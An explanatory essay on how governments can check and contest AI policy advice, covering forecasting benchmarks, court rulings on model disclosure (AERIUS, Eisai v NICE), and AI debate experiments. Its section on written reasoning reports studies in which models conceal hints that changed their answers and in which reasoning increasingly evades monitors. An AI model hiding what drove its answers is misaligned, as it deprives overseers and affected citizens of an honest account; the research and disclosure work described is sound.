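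### Leaked answers

An AI adviser that seems to predict past events may have read about them in training. Suppose an adviser would otherwise match the public's 2024 Brier score of 0.121, but a fifth of the answers were in its training data and it gets those exactly right. Its score would improve to about 0.097, which was the superforecasters' level.

The safest way to keep a model from already knowing the answers is to ask only about events that have not happened yet, as *ForecastBench* (2024) does, but this means waiting for the outcomes. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* uses a quicker method. It asks about events after the model's training ended and lets the model search only an archive of older pages. It also notes that the date of publication matters more than the date of the event, so a question about last quarter's growth is fair as long as the statistics agency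 has not released the figure. The training cutoff date still has to be right, because an archive cannot remove what the model learned in training.

Metaculus distrusts claims of superhuman forecasting based on past events, because many of the underlying studies have acknowledged information leaks (*AI forecasting in 2026*). Vivalt's precautions show how much work a careful test takes. She searched for earlier disclosures in talks, abstracts and the press, and asked the models to report any result they recognised. They recognised none in the final sample, though they recognised some from papers she had already excluded. The models still beat the naive baseline when she removed the best-predicted papers, up to half of the sample.

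### Advice about choices nobody makes

Most policy advice is about what will happen if the government does something. In the toll city, an adviser might give a 70% chance that traffic will fall by at least 15% with a £4 charge, and a 10% chance without one. If the council introduces the charge and traffic falls by 18%, that result counts towards the 70% forecast. Nobody can ever score the 10% forecast, because nobody can observe what traffic would have done without the charge. The case for the toll depended equally on both forecasts.

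Alexander reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested conditional questions about a year ago, AI systems did significantly worse on them. Experts he spoke to thought AI was still behind top superforecasters on such questions, and the institute expects better measurements in a few months.

Even an accurate conditional forecast can mislead about a policy's effect. Cities with good trains may have lighter traffic and be more likely to introduce tolls, so the forecast "if a city has a toll, its traffic will be light" could be right even if the toll did little. In Alexander's example, a party wins an election because the economy is bad, so its victory predicts a bad economy the next year without causing it. FutureSearch, which sells AI forecasts, accepts that conditional questions measure correlation. According to its *Introducing Decision Forecasts*, its system gives causal answers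 when a single person decides, the forecaster has the full context, the decision comes soon and it is hard to undo; few cabinet decisions meet all four conditions.

Advice can also change the outcome it predicts. Suppose an adviser gives each of 100 districts a 70% chance of a hospital crisis, and 70 of them would have one if nobody acted. Officials heed the warnings and prevent half of the crises, so only 35 districts have one and a perfectly calibrated adviser looks badly overconfident. Critics made much the same mistake about Report 9's projection of 510,000 deaths, which assumed no response. An adviser can guard against this by giving one probability that assumes no response and another that allows for the response it expects, but officials can score only the second.

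Some researchers use a model to estimate what would have happened without a policy. *No Note Is an Island* (2026) asked language models and 12 people the same 40 questions about five policy changes affecting a fact-checking feature on Weibo, a Chinese social network. To decide what each policy had done, the researchers fitted a statistical model to earlier activity and compared its estimate with what happened. They called any difference of up to 20% "stable", a threshold they chose after seeing how the answers divided. A high score in such a test shows that an adviser agrees with the researchers' model, which could be wrong.

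### Partial remedies

The easiest remedy is to score forecasts of intermediate results. The toll adviser could predict how many drivers will register by March and how many cars will enter in the first month. A bad record on these forecasts is a good reason to distrust the rest of the advice, but a good record is weaker evidence for trusting it, because an adviser can predict registrations well and still be wrong about what traffic would have done without the toll.

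Officials can also score conditional forecasts, such as what a policy would save if adopted, whenever the condition occurs, but they have to allow for how governments choose policies. Suppose that 100 policies would each save £10 million, and an adviser's estimates are £4 million too high for half of them and £4 million too low for the rest, so its average error is zero. If ministers adopt the 50 with the higher estimates, every adopted policy saves £4 million less than predicted, and officials can't score the underestimates because those policies were rejected. The results would wrongly suggest that the adviser always overestimates savings. A log of its predictions for every option, written before the decision, would at least show how much ministers had favoured the options with higher estimates.

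A random roll-out lets officials estimate what would have happened without the policy. The ministry offering free insulation to a million homes could draw lots to decide which half gets the offer in the first year. Apart from chance, the difference between the two halves that winter is the effect of the offer, and officials can compare it with the adviser's prediction. If ministers choose which regions go first, the comparison is weaker, because they tend to start where they expect success. Some policies cannot be split this way. Locking down every other house in a street, for example, would teach officials little about a lockdown's effect on a virus, because the virus spreads between houses.

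Departments that already run trials could ask their AI adviser for a prediction before each result arrives, as Vivalt did. This adds almost nothing to the cost of the trials and tests the adviser's causal claims directly. The resulting record applies best to programmes like those in the trials, which include nothing close to a national carbon tax.

Researchers can also use a simulated world, where they can see what happens both with and without a change. In *ForecastBench-Sim*, Lee, Merrill and Karger (2026) copied saved games of Freeciv, a strategy game, changed one thing, such as a country's form of government, and let the altered game run on. Each conditional question put to the models therefore had a known answer. Such tests may show whether a model can reason about interventions, but Lee and colleagues caution that the game is simplified, that their interventions are only a demonstration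 and that skill in the game may not transfer.

### The published records of two budget offices

Budget offices faced these problems before AI advisers existed. The US Congressional Budget Office checks its old projections and compares its economic forecasts with those of the administration and private forecasters. Britain set up the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) in 2010, partly because few people trusted forecasts that the chancellor controlled. The law requires the OBR to assume current policy and forbids it to study alternatives. Each year the OBR publishes a review of its errors, in which it tries to separate the effects of later policy from its own misjudgements.

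Neither office can prove that it is calibrated. In March 2025 the OBR put the chance that the government would meet its main budget rule at 54%. It would take about 194 forecasts to detect that events the OBR calls 50% likely happen 60% of the time. At two forecasts a year, that would take 97 years, even if overlapping forecasts were independent.

The reviews are still useful because they expose persistent errors. For years the OBR forecast a recovery in productivity growth that mostly didn't happen. Its own publications showed the pattern, and in November 2025 the OBR cut its forecast of long-run productivity growth to 1% a year.

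The records did not prevent political attacks, and critics sometimes used them as evidence. In 2017 CBO estimated that a Republican health bill would leave 24 million more people uninsured. The White House responded by pointing out that CBO had expected more than 20 million people to get insurance through the Obamacare exchanges in 2016, when the real number was about half that. That error did not show that the new estimate was too high.

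In 2025 the White House called CBO partisan over its estimates of the Republican tax bill. Senate Republicans chose to count expiring tax cuts as if they were already permanent. Under that method their bill would reduce deficits by about $0.5 trillion over ten years, while under the usual method it would add about $3.3 trillion. The two figures differ only in what they assume would have happened without the bill, so nobody could have used a record of accuracy to choose between them.

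In September 2022 the British chancellor, Kwasi Kwarteng, announced £45 billion of tax cuts without a forecast from the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), which had offered to prepare one. Government bond prices fell sharply, and he lost his job within a month. The missing forecast was probably only part of the cause, since investors had other reasons to sell and pension funds had to sell to raise cash. But in 2024 Parliament required the OBR to assess any very large tax or spending announcement, even if the Treasury doesn't ask. That law and investors' demand for an independent forecast protected the OBR more than its accuracy did.

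A department that publishes its AI adviser's record should expect opponents to quote the worst year. It can prepare by having its officials answer the same questions beforehand and publishing both sets of scores together.

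## What must be disclosed so that AI advice can be checked?

An adviser's published record shows how reliable it has been over many claims. But people who want to challenge one decision, and the judges who hear their appeals, need the material behind the advice on that decision. In 2017 the highest Dutch administrative court spelled out what that material includes, in a case involving the country's nitrogen model.

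### The 2017 ruling on AERIUS

In December 2015 the province of Noord-Brabant granted permits to six livestock farms near two protected peat bogs, the Groote Peel and the Deurnsche Peel & Mariapeel. It approved them under PAS, the national nitrogen programme, using results from AERIUS. A local conservation group, Werkgroep Behoud de Peel, appealed and complained that outsiders could hardly see the assumptions, forecasts and calculations behind PAS or AERIUS.

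The government let anyone open the AERIUS software on a public website, where 190 factsheets explained how it produced its results. RIVM, which manages the tool, also reported that it had researched the method and found it correct.

In its ruling of 17 May, the court (Raad van State, 2017) called the programme a "black box" to the people affected. They could not check how the government had reached a decision, so they would be at a disadvantage in court, and the judges could not review the decision properly either. The court required the responsible ministers to publish the choices, data and assumptions behind the programme in full, in time and without being asked, so that outsiders could assess them, or hire somebody to do so, and dispute them with reasons.

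The court then compared the documents with this duty and found gaps throughout. The programme relied on a forecast that nitrogen deposition would keep falling. Ammonia emissions had dropped by almost 70% since 1990, but the concentration of ammonia in the air had not fallen since 2000 and even seemed to be rising. The province said the forecast allowed for this, but no document showed how. The programme also assumed economic growth of 2.5% a year, a high figure that was treated as a safety buffer. The documents never gave the expected growth rate, so nobody could work out how big the buffer was.

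One factsheet listed the percentage of farms that each province expected to close, which helped determine how much the remaining farms could grow. The province cited a research report as part of the basis for these figures, but the court could not derive the percentages from it.

The clearest failure concerned projects that added less than 0.05 mol of nitrogen per hectare per year, which needed neither a permit nor a notification. The province relied on unpublished calculations showing that these projects together would add at most 7 mol, and less than 4 mol in most areas. Because the files were large and complex, officials had explained the calculations at a meeting in July 2016, but they did not invite the conservation group, and the slides did not contain the calculations.

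None of this proved that the forecasts were wrong, and the court accepted that a six-year programme needs assumptions and margins. But it wanted reasons for the margins, even when they looked generous. Official statisticians expected three farm measures to cut ammonia emissions by 13.4 kilotonnes a year, and the programme counted on only 6.4. The court found no explanation of why the remaining 7 kilotonnes would be enough to cover any shortfall. It told the ministers to supply the missing justification and thought they probably could. The programme was struck down two years later for a different reason.

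Benhadi (2019), in *Geautomatiseerde besluitvorming in het omgevingsrecht*, argues that the duty was not new, because the court had imposed much the same one in two cases about noise. In 2015, in a case about Groningen's southern ring road, the minister admitted that an expert could not check the noise study from the published maps and data. She argued that the model's coordinates were too large to publish and that the objectors could have made an appointment to see them. The court replied that a government must supply such data unprompted. If the files are too big for an annex, the government can put them online and refer to them in the report. If that is impossible, it must state in the report where people can inspect them. In 2016 the court added that letting people ask for the data is not enough if nobody tells them they can.

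### A disclosure file for an AI adviser

An AI adviser's choices, data and assumptions are scattered across a conversation, web searches and the model itself. A department can record most of them in a disclosure file saved with each piece of advice.

Suppose the toll city's transport office uses an AI adviser to write a one-page memo for the council. The memo states that a £4 charge would remove 8,000 cars a day and raise £128,000, and recommends starting next spring. The file might contain the following.

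| Item | Part of the Dutch duty | Entry for the toll memo |
|---|---|---|
| Question asked | Choices | "Write a one-page memo on the benefits of a £4 charge" |
| Instructions | Choices | The office's standing instructions, which tell the system to write for councillors and give one headline figure |
| Model and version | Choices | The model's name, dated version and settings, and the time of the run |
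| Sources retrieved | Data | The search terms and all 11 pages that the system opened, of which it cited 4 |
| Code and data | Data and assumptions | The traffic counts and the program, including the 5% of drivers that each pound keeps away |
| Repeated runs | Assumptions | 20 runs, of which 13 used 5%, 5 used 3% and 2 used 7% |
| Human edits | Choices | An official deleted a sentence warning that the studies came from cities with better trains |
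| Rejected alternatives | Choices | A £2 charge, a parking levy, and the rival model in which a fifth of drivers switch to the train |

A councillor who reads only the memo sees a confident recommendation. The file shows that the official asked only about benefits, which explains why the memo mentions no costs. It also contains the instruction to give one figure, which explains why the memo gives no range. The shopkeepers' association can open the seven pages that the system read but did not cite, and check whether they contradict the recommendation.

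AERIUS gives the same answer every time and its makers could have written down every assumption, so the Dutch case did not call for repeated runs. Nobody chose the 5% in the memo, and the easiest way to find out what other rates the system might have produced is to run it again. At 3% the charge would raise £140,800 and at 7% it would raise £115,200, so seven of the twenty runs would have given the council a different figure. Twenty runs are a reasonable start, but they have a 12% chance of missing an answer that the system gives one time in ten. It takes 29 runs to bring that chance below 5%.

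The court's other conditions apply without much change. Timely disclosure means the file is public while people can still object. When Stephen Eglen reran Imperial College's epidemic code, his results came out about two months after the lockdown they might have informed. Unprompted disclosure means the memo links to the file, so people don't have to find out that it exists and then ask for it. A department can't withhold a file because it is large, as the minister in the Groningen case learned, but it should put a one-page summary on top. The 190 factsheets show that a government can publish a lot and still leave out what a critic needs.

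Software can record most of these items automatically, and repeated runs of a short memo cost little. The official mainly has to explain the edits and the rejected alternatives. Some material, such as medical records or security assessments, has to stay private. The file should then list what was left out and why, and an independent checker should see that material in confidence, as a separate team did with the Harvard data on soot and early death.

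### Whether the written reasoning is the real reasoning

A disclosure file records a system's inputs and outputs. It cannot show what the model learned in training, or why it gave one study more weight than another. Benhadi describes a noise program that ignored a correction someone had entered because the rules did not allow it. Similarly, a study in the file may have had no influence on the memo. Only a test, such as replacing the study and running the system again, can show whether it did.

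Many AI systems write out step-by-step reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Publishing it helps others check the advice only if the reasoning is faithful, meaning that it reflects what actually produced the answer.

To test whether a model's written reasoning discloses what influenced its answer, researchers ask it a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with an added cue, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is D. If the model switches to D, the cue probably influenced it, and the researchers check whether the reasoning mentions the cue. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, found that models trained to reason at length described such cues much more reliably than older types of model, including GPT-4o.

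Even the more reliable models often failed to mention what had changed their answers. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, reports an earlier study by Chen and colleagues in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet, when a hint changed its answer, mentioned the hint only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Young then ran the test on 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint in 41,832 runs. The models mentioned the hint between 39.7% and 89.9% of the time, and a model's training method predicted its rate better than its size did. The average was 53.9% for hints that invite sycophancy, the kind most similar to a minister letting her preference show.

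The answers that users see reveal even less. Young's keyword search found an acknowledgement of the hint in about 87.5% of the private reasoning but only about 28.6% of the final answers. A follow-up on the same data, *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), found that the private reasoning and the visible answer diverged in 55.4% of the cases where a hint had worked. The rate ranged from 19.6% to 94.7% across models. DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, which had the best score for mentioning hints in its reasoning, diverged in 92.5% of cases. A department that files only the final memo could therefore lose the only record of what influenced it. Companies that sell closed models often show customers only a summary of the reasoning, so a government may have to negotiate for the full text.

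These percentages come from quizzes with planted hints and would not carry over directly to policy memos. They also depend on how cases are classified. Young reports that three methods applied to the same cases gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. But unfaithful reasoning also occurs without hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) describes a model that answered "no" to two logically opposed questions and gave a plausible argument each time. An official can check for this in a minute by asking whether a toll would raise more than a parking levy and then, in a new conversation, whether the levy would raise more than the toll.

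Written reasoning is still worth filing. Young cites Baker and colleagues' argument that it can help people spot bad behaviour even if it is an imperfect account of what happens inside the model. If the reasoning mentions the minister's known opinion, that is good evidence of a problem, but leaving the opinion out is only weak evidence that there is none. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) argues that how much the reasoning matters depends on the task's difficulty.

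The evidence may get weaker as models improve. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. He adds that OpenAI has reported a similar change, in that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning gives monitors less to work with than GPT-5.6 Sol's. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is also cautious about monitoring. Its *Technical primer* (2026) warns that the limits of many techniques are poorly understood and that some of the most useful could degrade.

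Interpretability research tries to avoid the problem by examining a model's internal activity directly. Anthropic has trained Claude to translate that activity into readable text, and it reports finding an internal workspace that holds thoughts which never appear in the output. The company already uses such tools in its monitoring. But Lindsey's team thinks they are not yet reliable enough to be the primary safeguard, and it has shifted from trying to explain models completely towards safety work with nearer results. Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier, according to Smith in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. The tools also need access to the model's internals, so with a closed model the supplier reports on its own product. A ministry can accept such a report in addition to the disclosure file but should not accept it as a replacement.

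### Open models and stronger closed ones

A government that uses an open-weight model does not depend on the supplier for access. A department can keep a copy on its own machines and put the same question to the same model years later. It can also record a checksum, a short code that changes if anybody alters the file. The Noord-Brabant permits date from 2015 and lost their legal basis in 2019, and a company might well have retired a closed model in that time. Opponents can also download the model and test it without the supplier's permission.

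Downloadable weights alone do not guarantee this. Young used his 12 models through a commercial service, and a department that rents an open model this way relies on the host much as it would with a closed one. The same settings may also produce different answers. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab asked an open model the same question 1,000 times with the randomness switched off and got 80 different answers. The answers varied because servers process requests in groups of varying size. After the researchers rewrote part of the software, all 1,000 answers were the same.

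The best open models trail the best closed models by some months, so choosing an open model means some loss of quality. This matters more for hard analysis than for sorting consultation replies. An exact rerun shows where an answer came from, but not whether it is right, so being able to rerun a weaker model does not make up for its mistakes.

For estimates, a department can often use the strongest closed model and still have its work checked, because anybody can rerun the code of a policy model that the AI wrote, even after the AI system has gone. A recommendation doesn't reduce to code in this way, but the department could put the same question to a frozen open model and file both answers. Disagreement between them would be a useful warning, while agreement would be less informative, since language models from different companies tend to make the same mistakes.

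### What registers and information requests reveal

Governments already disclose some of their use of AI in public registers. Britain has a standard form for describing algorithmic tools, the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, and made it mandatory for central departments in February 2024. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee (2025), in *Use of AI in Government*, counted only 33 published records as of January 2025. Yet in a 2023 National Audit Office survey, 32 of 87 public bodies were already using AI, and many more were planning to.

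The Netherlands opened its algorithm register in December 2022. Two years later, the Netherlands Court of Audit (2024), in *Focus on AI in central government*, asked 70 government organisations which AI systems they used, and they listed 433. About 5% of these (some 22) were in the register. The list included experiments, which makes the gap look worse than it was, and the register has grown since. But the auditors found most of the systems only by asking, which a member of the public cannot easily do.

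Even a complete register would not meet the duty that the court set in 2017, because a register describes a tool and the court required disclosure of the material behind particular permits. Citizens need the register to learn that a system exists and the disclosure file to check what it did.

Freedom of information law can be used to obtain records of how individual officials use AI. In March 2025 the magazine *New Scientist* obtained ChatGPT records of Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary. His department had refused a request for his whole history, which mixed personal and official use, but it released what he had asked in his official role. He had asked why small and medium-sized British businesses were slow to adopt AI, which podcasts he should appear on, and what terms such as "antimatter" and "quantum" meant. The department said that his use of ChatGPT did not replace the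 advice he received from officials.

The questions were mostly harmless, and the release set a useful precedent by treating a minister's conversation with a chatbot as an official record. It also shows why the record should include the question. A person who asks why firms are slow has already assumed that they are, and the system will probably explain the slowness without checking whether it exists. But the public learned of these exchanges only because a journalist asked for them after the minister had mentioned using the tool. The Dutch court had ruled that, for nitrogen, disclosure could not depend on someone asking.

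### Whether openness costs trust

Officials often fear that the public will trust them less if they admit uncertainty or the use of AI. Experiments give them little reason to worry about admitting uncertainty, but more reason to worry about disclosing the use of AI.

Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, ran five experiments, one of them on the BBC News website, with 5,780 people in total. Participants read a fact about a subject such as unemployment or migration, given as a number alone, with a numerical range, or with a sentence saying that the true figure could be somewhat higher or lower. People noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the number and its source fell only slightly, and mostly when the uncertainty was in words.

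John Kerr and colleagues (2023) repeated the test with COVID-19 statistics and 10,519 people in several countries. A numerical range lowered trust in the number only slightly, if at all, and had no effect on trust in the source. In their other experiments, vague statements of uncertainty lowered trust in both, though not in every context. The toll memo would therefore lose little trust by printing "£115,200 to £140,800", and might lose more by saying the estimate is "subject to uncertainty".

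Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner (2020) ran five survey experiments on COVID-19 projections with more than 6,000 Americans. Playing down uncertainty raised support in the short term, but when the projections later changed, the gain shrank and trust in science could even fall. Stressing uncertainty also reduced trust in some contexts, so the case for disclosing uncertainty is weaker for forecasts than for official statistics.

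Disclosing AI use has a clearer drawback. In *The transparency dilemma* (2025), Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann report 13 experiments in which people trusted someone less after learning that the person had used AI. Disclosure lowered trust by 16% among students whose professor used AI for grading, by 18% among investors judging a firm that used it in advertising, and by 20% among clients of a graphic designer who used it. Rewording the disclosure or making it compulsory did not remove the effect, but it was weaker among people who liked technology or thought AI accurate.

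Trust fell even further when a third party exposed the use of AI. This is a good argument for disclosure if exposure is likely, as it was for South Africa's draft AI policy and Deloitte's reports. But somebody who hides the use of AI and is never caught keeps more trust than somebody who discloses it. A government that wants its departments to disclose therefore can't rely on their self-interest and needs a rule.

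Disclosing that advice came from AI may reduce trust less if the disclosure also lists sources. In *"Or They Could Just Not Use It?"*, Benjamin Toff and Felix Simon showed 1,483 Americans news articles written by AI, with or without a label saying so. Readers trusted the labelled articles less, even though they did not rate them as less accurate or less fair. Listing the sources that the system had used largely cancelled the effect. A label alone gives readers a reason for suspicion, but adding sources gives them something to check, even if few do.

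These readers were judging a single news article, and councillors who receive AI-assisted memos every week may react differently. The experiments compared the same work with and without a disclosure, so they cannot show whether disclosure helps people tell a careful memo from a careless one. The public is right to have less trust in an AI system's first draft that an official sent out unread.

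## How can affected people and opposing experts contest AI advice?

Suppose the toll city publishes the full disclosure file behind its memo, and a shopkeeper doubts the 5% figure. Her objection will have no effect unless she can try a different figure, see whether the recommendation changes, and get an answer from someone with the power to revise it. English judges dealt with much the same problem in 2008, when a drug company wanted to test the model behind a decision on its product.

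### The working model in Eisai v NICE

The National Institute for Health and Clinical Excellence (NICE) advised the National Health Service on which treatments were worth their cost. For each treatment, it estimated the cost of adding one quality-adjusted life year (QALY), a unit that combines length and quality of life. According to the High Court in *Servier Laboratories Ltd v National Institute for Health & Clinical Excellence* (2009), NICE generally accepted treatments costing up to about £20,000 per QALY and rarely recommended one above £30,000.

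NICE recommended a group of Alzheimer's drugs, including Eisai's Aricept, only for moderately severe dementia. This excluded most patients, according to *Health technology appraisal and the courts* (Syrett, 2011). The advice relied on a computer model that a university had built. NICE gave Eisai a read-only copy, so the company could not change a number and recalculate.

Suppose a drug costs an extra £1,000 a year and the model estimates that it adds 0.03 QALYs, or about £33,000 per QALY. At 0.04 the figure would be £25,000, and the drug might be approved. Anyone can do that sum by hand, but a real model has many linked inputs, so a company that finds a wrong one can't tell whether correcting it would change the result, and the agency can reply that it would make no difference.

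In *Eisai Ltd v National Institute for Health and Clinical Excellence*, decided on 1 May 2008, the Court of Appeal disagreed with the first judge, who thought Eisai had enough information to comment. The judges held that the read-only copy put companies "at a significant disadvantage in challenging the reliability of the model", even though the copy contained all the relevant information.

NICE argued that releasing a working copy of the model could add two or three months to its work. The court replied that the process was already long, and that judges should be very slow to let administrative burdens override fairness. NICE also argued that the model was confidential, but the government had commissioned and paid for it for this purpose, and the contract did not require secrecy. NICE's general openness counted against it, because the model was the one thing it had held back.

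PharmaTimes' *NICE Aricept court ruling* reported that the court ordered NICE to give the working model to everyone taking part in the consultation, who then had 42 days to examine it and respond. The court did not say whether the drug was worth its price. According to Scrip's *UK Law Lords refuse NICE appeal in Eisai case*, NICE later accepted that it must release working models to consultation participants on request.

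### Secret data and missing reasons

The next dispute is closer to what a buyer of a commercial AI system would face. NICE refused to show the drug company Servier any version of the model behind its advice on osteoporosis. The model used equations for fracture risk that Professor John Kanis had supplied in confidence. Even a read-only copy would have let others work out the equations. NICE had not shown the data to its own committee.

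The High Court ruled that NICE should normally disclose everything and should promise secrecy only in exceptional cases. Even when such a promise was justified, NICE had to take all reasonable steps to get permission to disclose. A short exchange of emails with Kanis, in which each side misunderstood the other, was not enough.

AI suppliers will ask for secrecy too. Challengers seldom need the supplier's weights, but they do need to put altered questions to the same system, and a department can include a right to do so in the contract before it buys. This would probably satisfy an English judge. In a 2009 case that Syrett describes, it was lawful for NICE to withhold its modified version of a company's model because the company had written the original and could test other assumptions itself.

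Servier's appeal was about how NICE had responded to its evidence. In a subgroup of 1,876 older women with weak bones, those taking Servier's drug had 36% fewer hip fractures than those taking a placebo. The European medicines regulator had advised on the choice of subgroup and accepted the result. NICE's committee wrote that it "did not accept" the estimate but gave no reason. In court, NICE's experts explained that results from subgroups chosen after a trial has begun are often unreliable.

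In *Servier Laboratories Ltd v National Institute for Health and Clinical Excellence* (2010), the Court of Appeal found NICE's reason for discounting a subgroup result too general, because it did not explain what was wrong with that particular subgroup. The judges ordered a fresh decision instead of letting NICE add reasons, partly because an agency might use the opportunity to defend a flawed decision. That danger is greater with an AI adviser, which can write a fluent justification for any decision in seconds. Its reasons count only if an official adopted them when making the decision.

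### How far judges will go

Syrett compared challenges to drug agencies in England, Australia and New Zealand. Challengers won four cases, all because the procedure was unfair, while arguments about the evidence routinely failed. Winning may not change the agency's decision. A New Zealand court ordered the country's drug agency to consult on paying for 12 months of Herceptin, a breast cancer drug. The agency received more than 300 responses and kept its decision, but a newly elected government then funded the 12 months.

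In environmental and planning disputes, Dutch administrative judges can ask STAB, a foundation of independent experts, to investigate and report. Both sides may comment, and judges usually follow the report unless somebody gives concrete reasons to doubt it. A conservation group that can't afford its own experts can therefore get a neutral check. STAB's experts still need access to the material they are checking, which the 2017 AERIUS ruling on disclosure helps to provide.

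In the United States, judges can strike down agency decisions that are "arbitrary" or "capricious". They usually defer to an agency's choice of model, but they expect the agency to explain its assumptions and to use a model that fits the subject. In 1994 a federal appeals court rejected EPA's use of a generic air pollution model for one industrial chemical because the chemical did not behave as the model assumed. In 2007 the same court struck down parts of a rule on truck drivers' hours because the agency had not let the public comment on the method behind its crash risk model, a fault close to the one in Eisai.

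English judges were once less demanding. In 1980 the House of Lords, then the highest court, upheld an inspector's refusal to let objectors to two stretches of motorway cross-examine officials about their traffic forecasts.

SyRI, a Dutch system for detecting fraud in benefits, allowances and taxes, combined data from several agencies to flag people for investigation. The state kept the risk model and its indicators secret, arguing that people could otherwise change their behaviour to avoid detection. In *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020), The Hague District Court ruled that the law behind the system violated the right to respect for private life. *Dutch Court Rules Welfare Surveillance System Violates ECHR*, a summary by the civil liberties group Liberties, says the court ruled this way because SyRI was "not transparent and controllable", and mentions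 a risk of discrimination against people in poor neighbourhoods.

The challengers to SyRI did not have to prove that it had flagged the wrong person, because its secrecy helped to make the law behind it invalid. The ruling is therefore a strong precedent for challenging systems that judge individuals. It would help much less against advice on a toll or a school closure, which usually doesn't intrude on anyone's private life. Challengers there would have to argue that the procedure was unfair.

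### Is an AI system more opaque than an expert?

Human experts can't fully explain their judgments either. A doctor on NICE's committee cannot list everything that leads her to trust one trial more than another, and the law doesn't require her to. In an Australian case that Syrett describes, the judge said that an expert committee may draw on its own knowledge without setting it out, as long as the affected company can contradict the material against it.

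An AI adviser is easier to examine than an expert in one respect, because it can answer the same question many times without remembering its earlier answers. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) develops the idea of verifying an AI's claims without seeing inside it. A person accepts a claim only after it passes checks, each with a known limit on its chance of letting a false claim through. If five independent checks each miss a false claim 30% of the time, all five will miss it about once in 400 times. The AI's answers can influence what the person asks next, so the limit has to hold however the conversation goes. The method works better for claims that somebody can check, such as the number of children in a district, than for a claim that closing a school is the best choice.

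An AI adviser is worse than a human expert in other respects. People know roughly what a medical degree implies, and opponents can cross-examine an expert, who can also lose her reputation. An AI adviser may do a hard task well and fail a similar but easier one, and it has no career to lose. Its hidden reasoning differs from an expert's only in degree, but the lack of anyone who answers for its advice is a difference in kind. A procedure for contesting AI advice therefore has to provide a person who answers for it.

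### One challenge, from notice to record

Suppose a county council asks an AI adviser which of its small primary schools to close, and the adviser recommends Millbrook, which has 80 pupils. The adviser has written a short program that forecasts 62 pupils by 2031. Closing the school would save £290,000 a year in running costs, but buses for the 32 pupils who would live too far from the next school would cost £48,000, leaving a net saving of £242,000. The council has already said it will close a school only if it expects fewer than 70 pupils and a saving of at least £150,000.

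First, the council tells parents and staff about the recommendation well before the vote, says that it came from an AI adviser, and links to the disclosure file. English law doesn't always require consultation, and in 1995 a court held that the government could close a failing school without it. Millbrook is small but not failing, so the council has time to consult.

Next the council gives the parents access to the same model version, instructions and documents it used, and a working copy of the program. They first ask the original question 20 times, and the adviser recommends Millbrook in 17 runs. If it had done so in only five, they would have learned that the system had changed or that the council had relied on an unusual run.

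The council also pays for reruns of the program, because access is of little use to people who can't operate it. It spends £1,500 on two days' work by an independent analyst of the parents' choice. The parents tell the analyst that the forecast leaves out 120 homes with planning permission. At one primary-age child for every four homes, these add 30 pupils and raise the forecast to 92. The parents add that the program measured distances in straight lines across a river with one bridge. With road distances, 60 pupils would need a bus, which would cost £90,000 and cut the saving to £200,000.

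The analyst then adds the planning permissions to the adviser's documents and asks the original question 20 more times. The adviser now recommends Millbrook in six of them, and in each of those six it either left out the new homes or assumed that nobody would have moved in by 2031.

A named official must then answer each objection with reasons specific to it, as the court required of NICE. She needs the power to change the recommendation, for the same reason that US bank supervisors ask for "effective challenge". She accepts the point about the river. She expects only half of the homes to be occupied by 2031, which adds 15 pupils and brings the forecast to 77. Closure would meet the council's rule only if fewer than about 27% of the homes were occupied by then. The two sides can now argue about the share of homes occupied by 2031, and the developer's building schedule would help to settle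 it.

The parents get 42 days to object, as in the Eisai order, and the council gets 21 days to reply. The councillors can't vote until it has replied. A long delay would favour the council, because families leave a school they expect to close, and that alone could make the forecast of 62 come true.

Finally, the council publishes a record of what changed.

| Objection | Original analysis | Parents' rerun | Council's answer | Effect |
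|---|---|---|---|---|
| The forecast leaves out 120 new homes | 62 pupils | 92 pupils | Accepts in part: half the homes in use by 2031 | 77 pupils, above the limit of 70 |
| The program ignores the river | Saves £242,000 | Saves £200,000 | Accepts | None alone, since £200,000 is above £150,000 |
| The village would lose its only hall | Not considered | Nothing to rerun | Refers the question to councillors | Councillors must weigh it if closure comes up again |

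The council withdraws the recommendation. A rerun could not have settled the objection about the hall, because it concerns what the council should value. Without the record, an official could quietly drop that objection because it has no number attached.

### Two AI systems arguing opposite sides

Most parents' groups will never have an analyst, but they can have their own AI system. Whether that helps depends partly on whether people judge more accurately after hearing two AI systems argue opposite sides. Researchers call this debate, and usually compare it with consultancy, in which a single system argues for one answer, which may be right or wrong.

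*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports the newest experiments, with 507 human participants in all. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued about little-known scientific and technological developments, and people chose between two statements before and after reading the exchange. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. With a single adviser, accuracy changed little, from 51.3% to 48.8%. The researchers had made sure that about half the participants began with a false general belief, which partly explains the low starting accuracy. Even after the debate, accuracy was not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

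Combining group members' separate votes and giving more weight to confident ones raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Letting people discuss the debate afterwards did not improve accuracy further. A council could easily apply this by having its members write down their votes before they talk.

Weaker AI models made less reliable judges. In the tests without implanted beliefs, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop may be due to chance. An agency therefore has little reason to use a cheap model as the judge.

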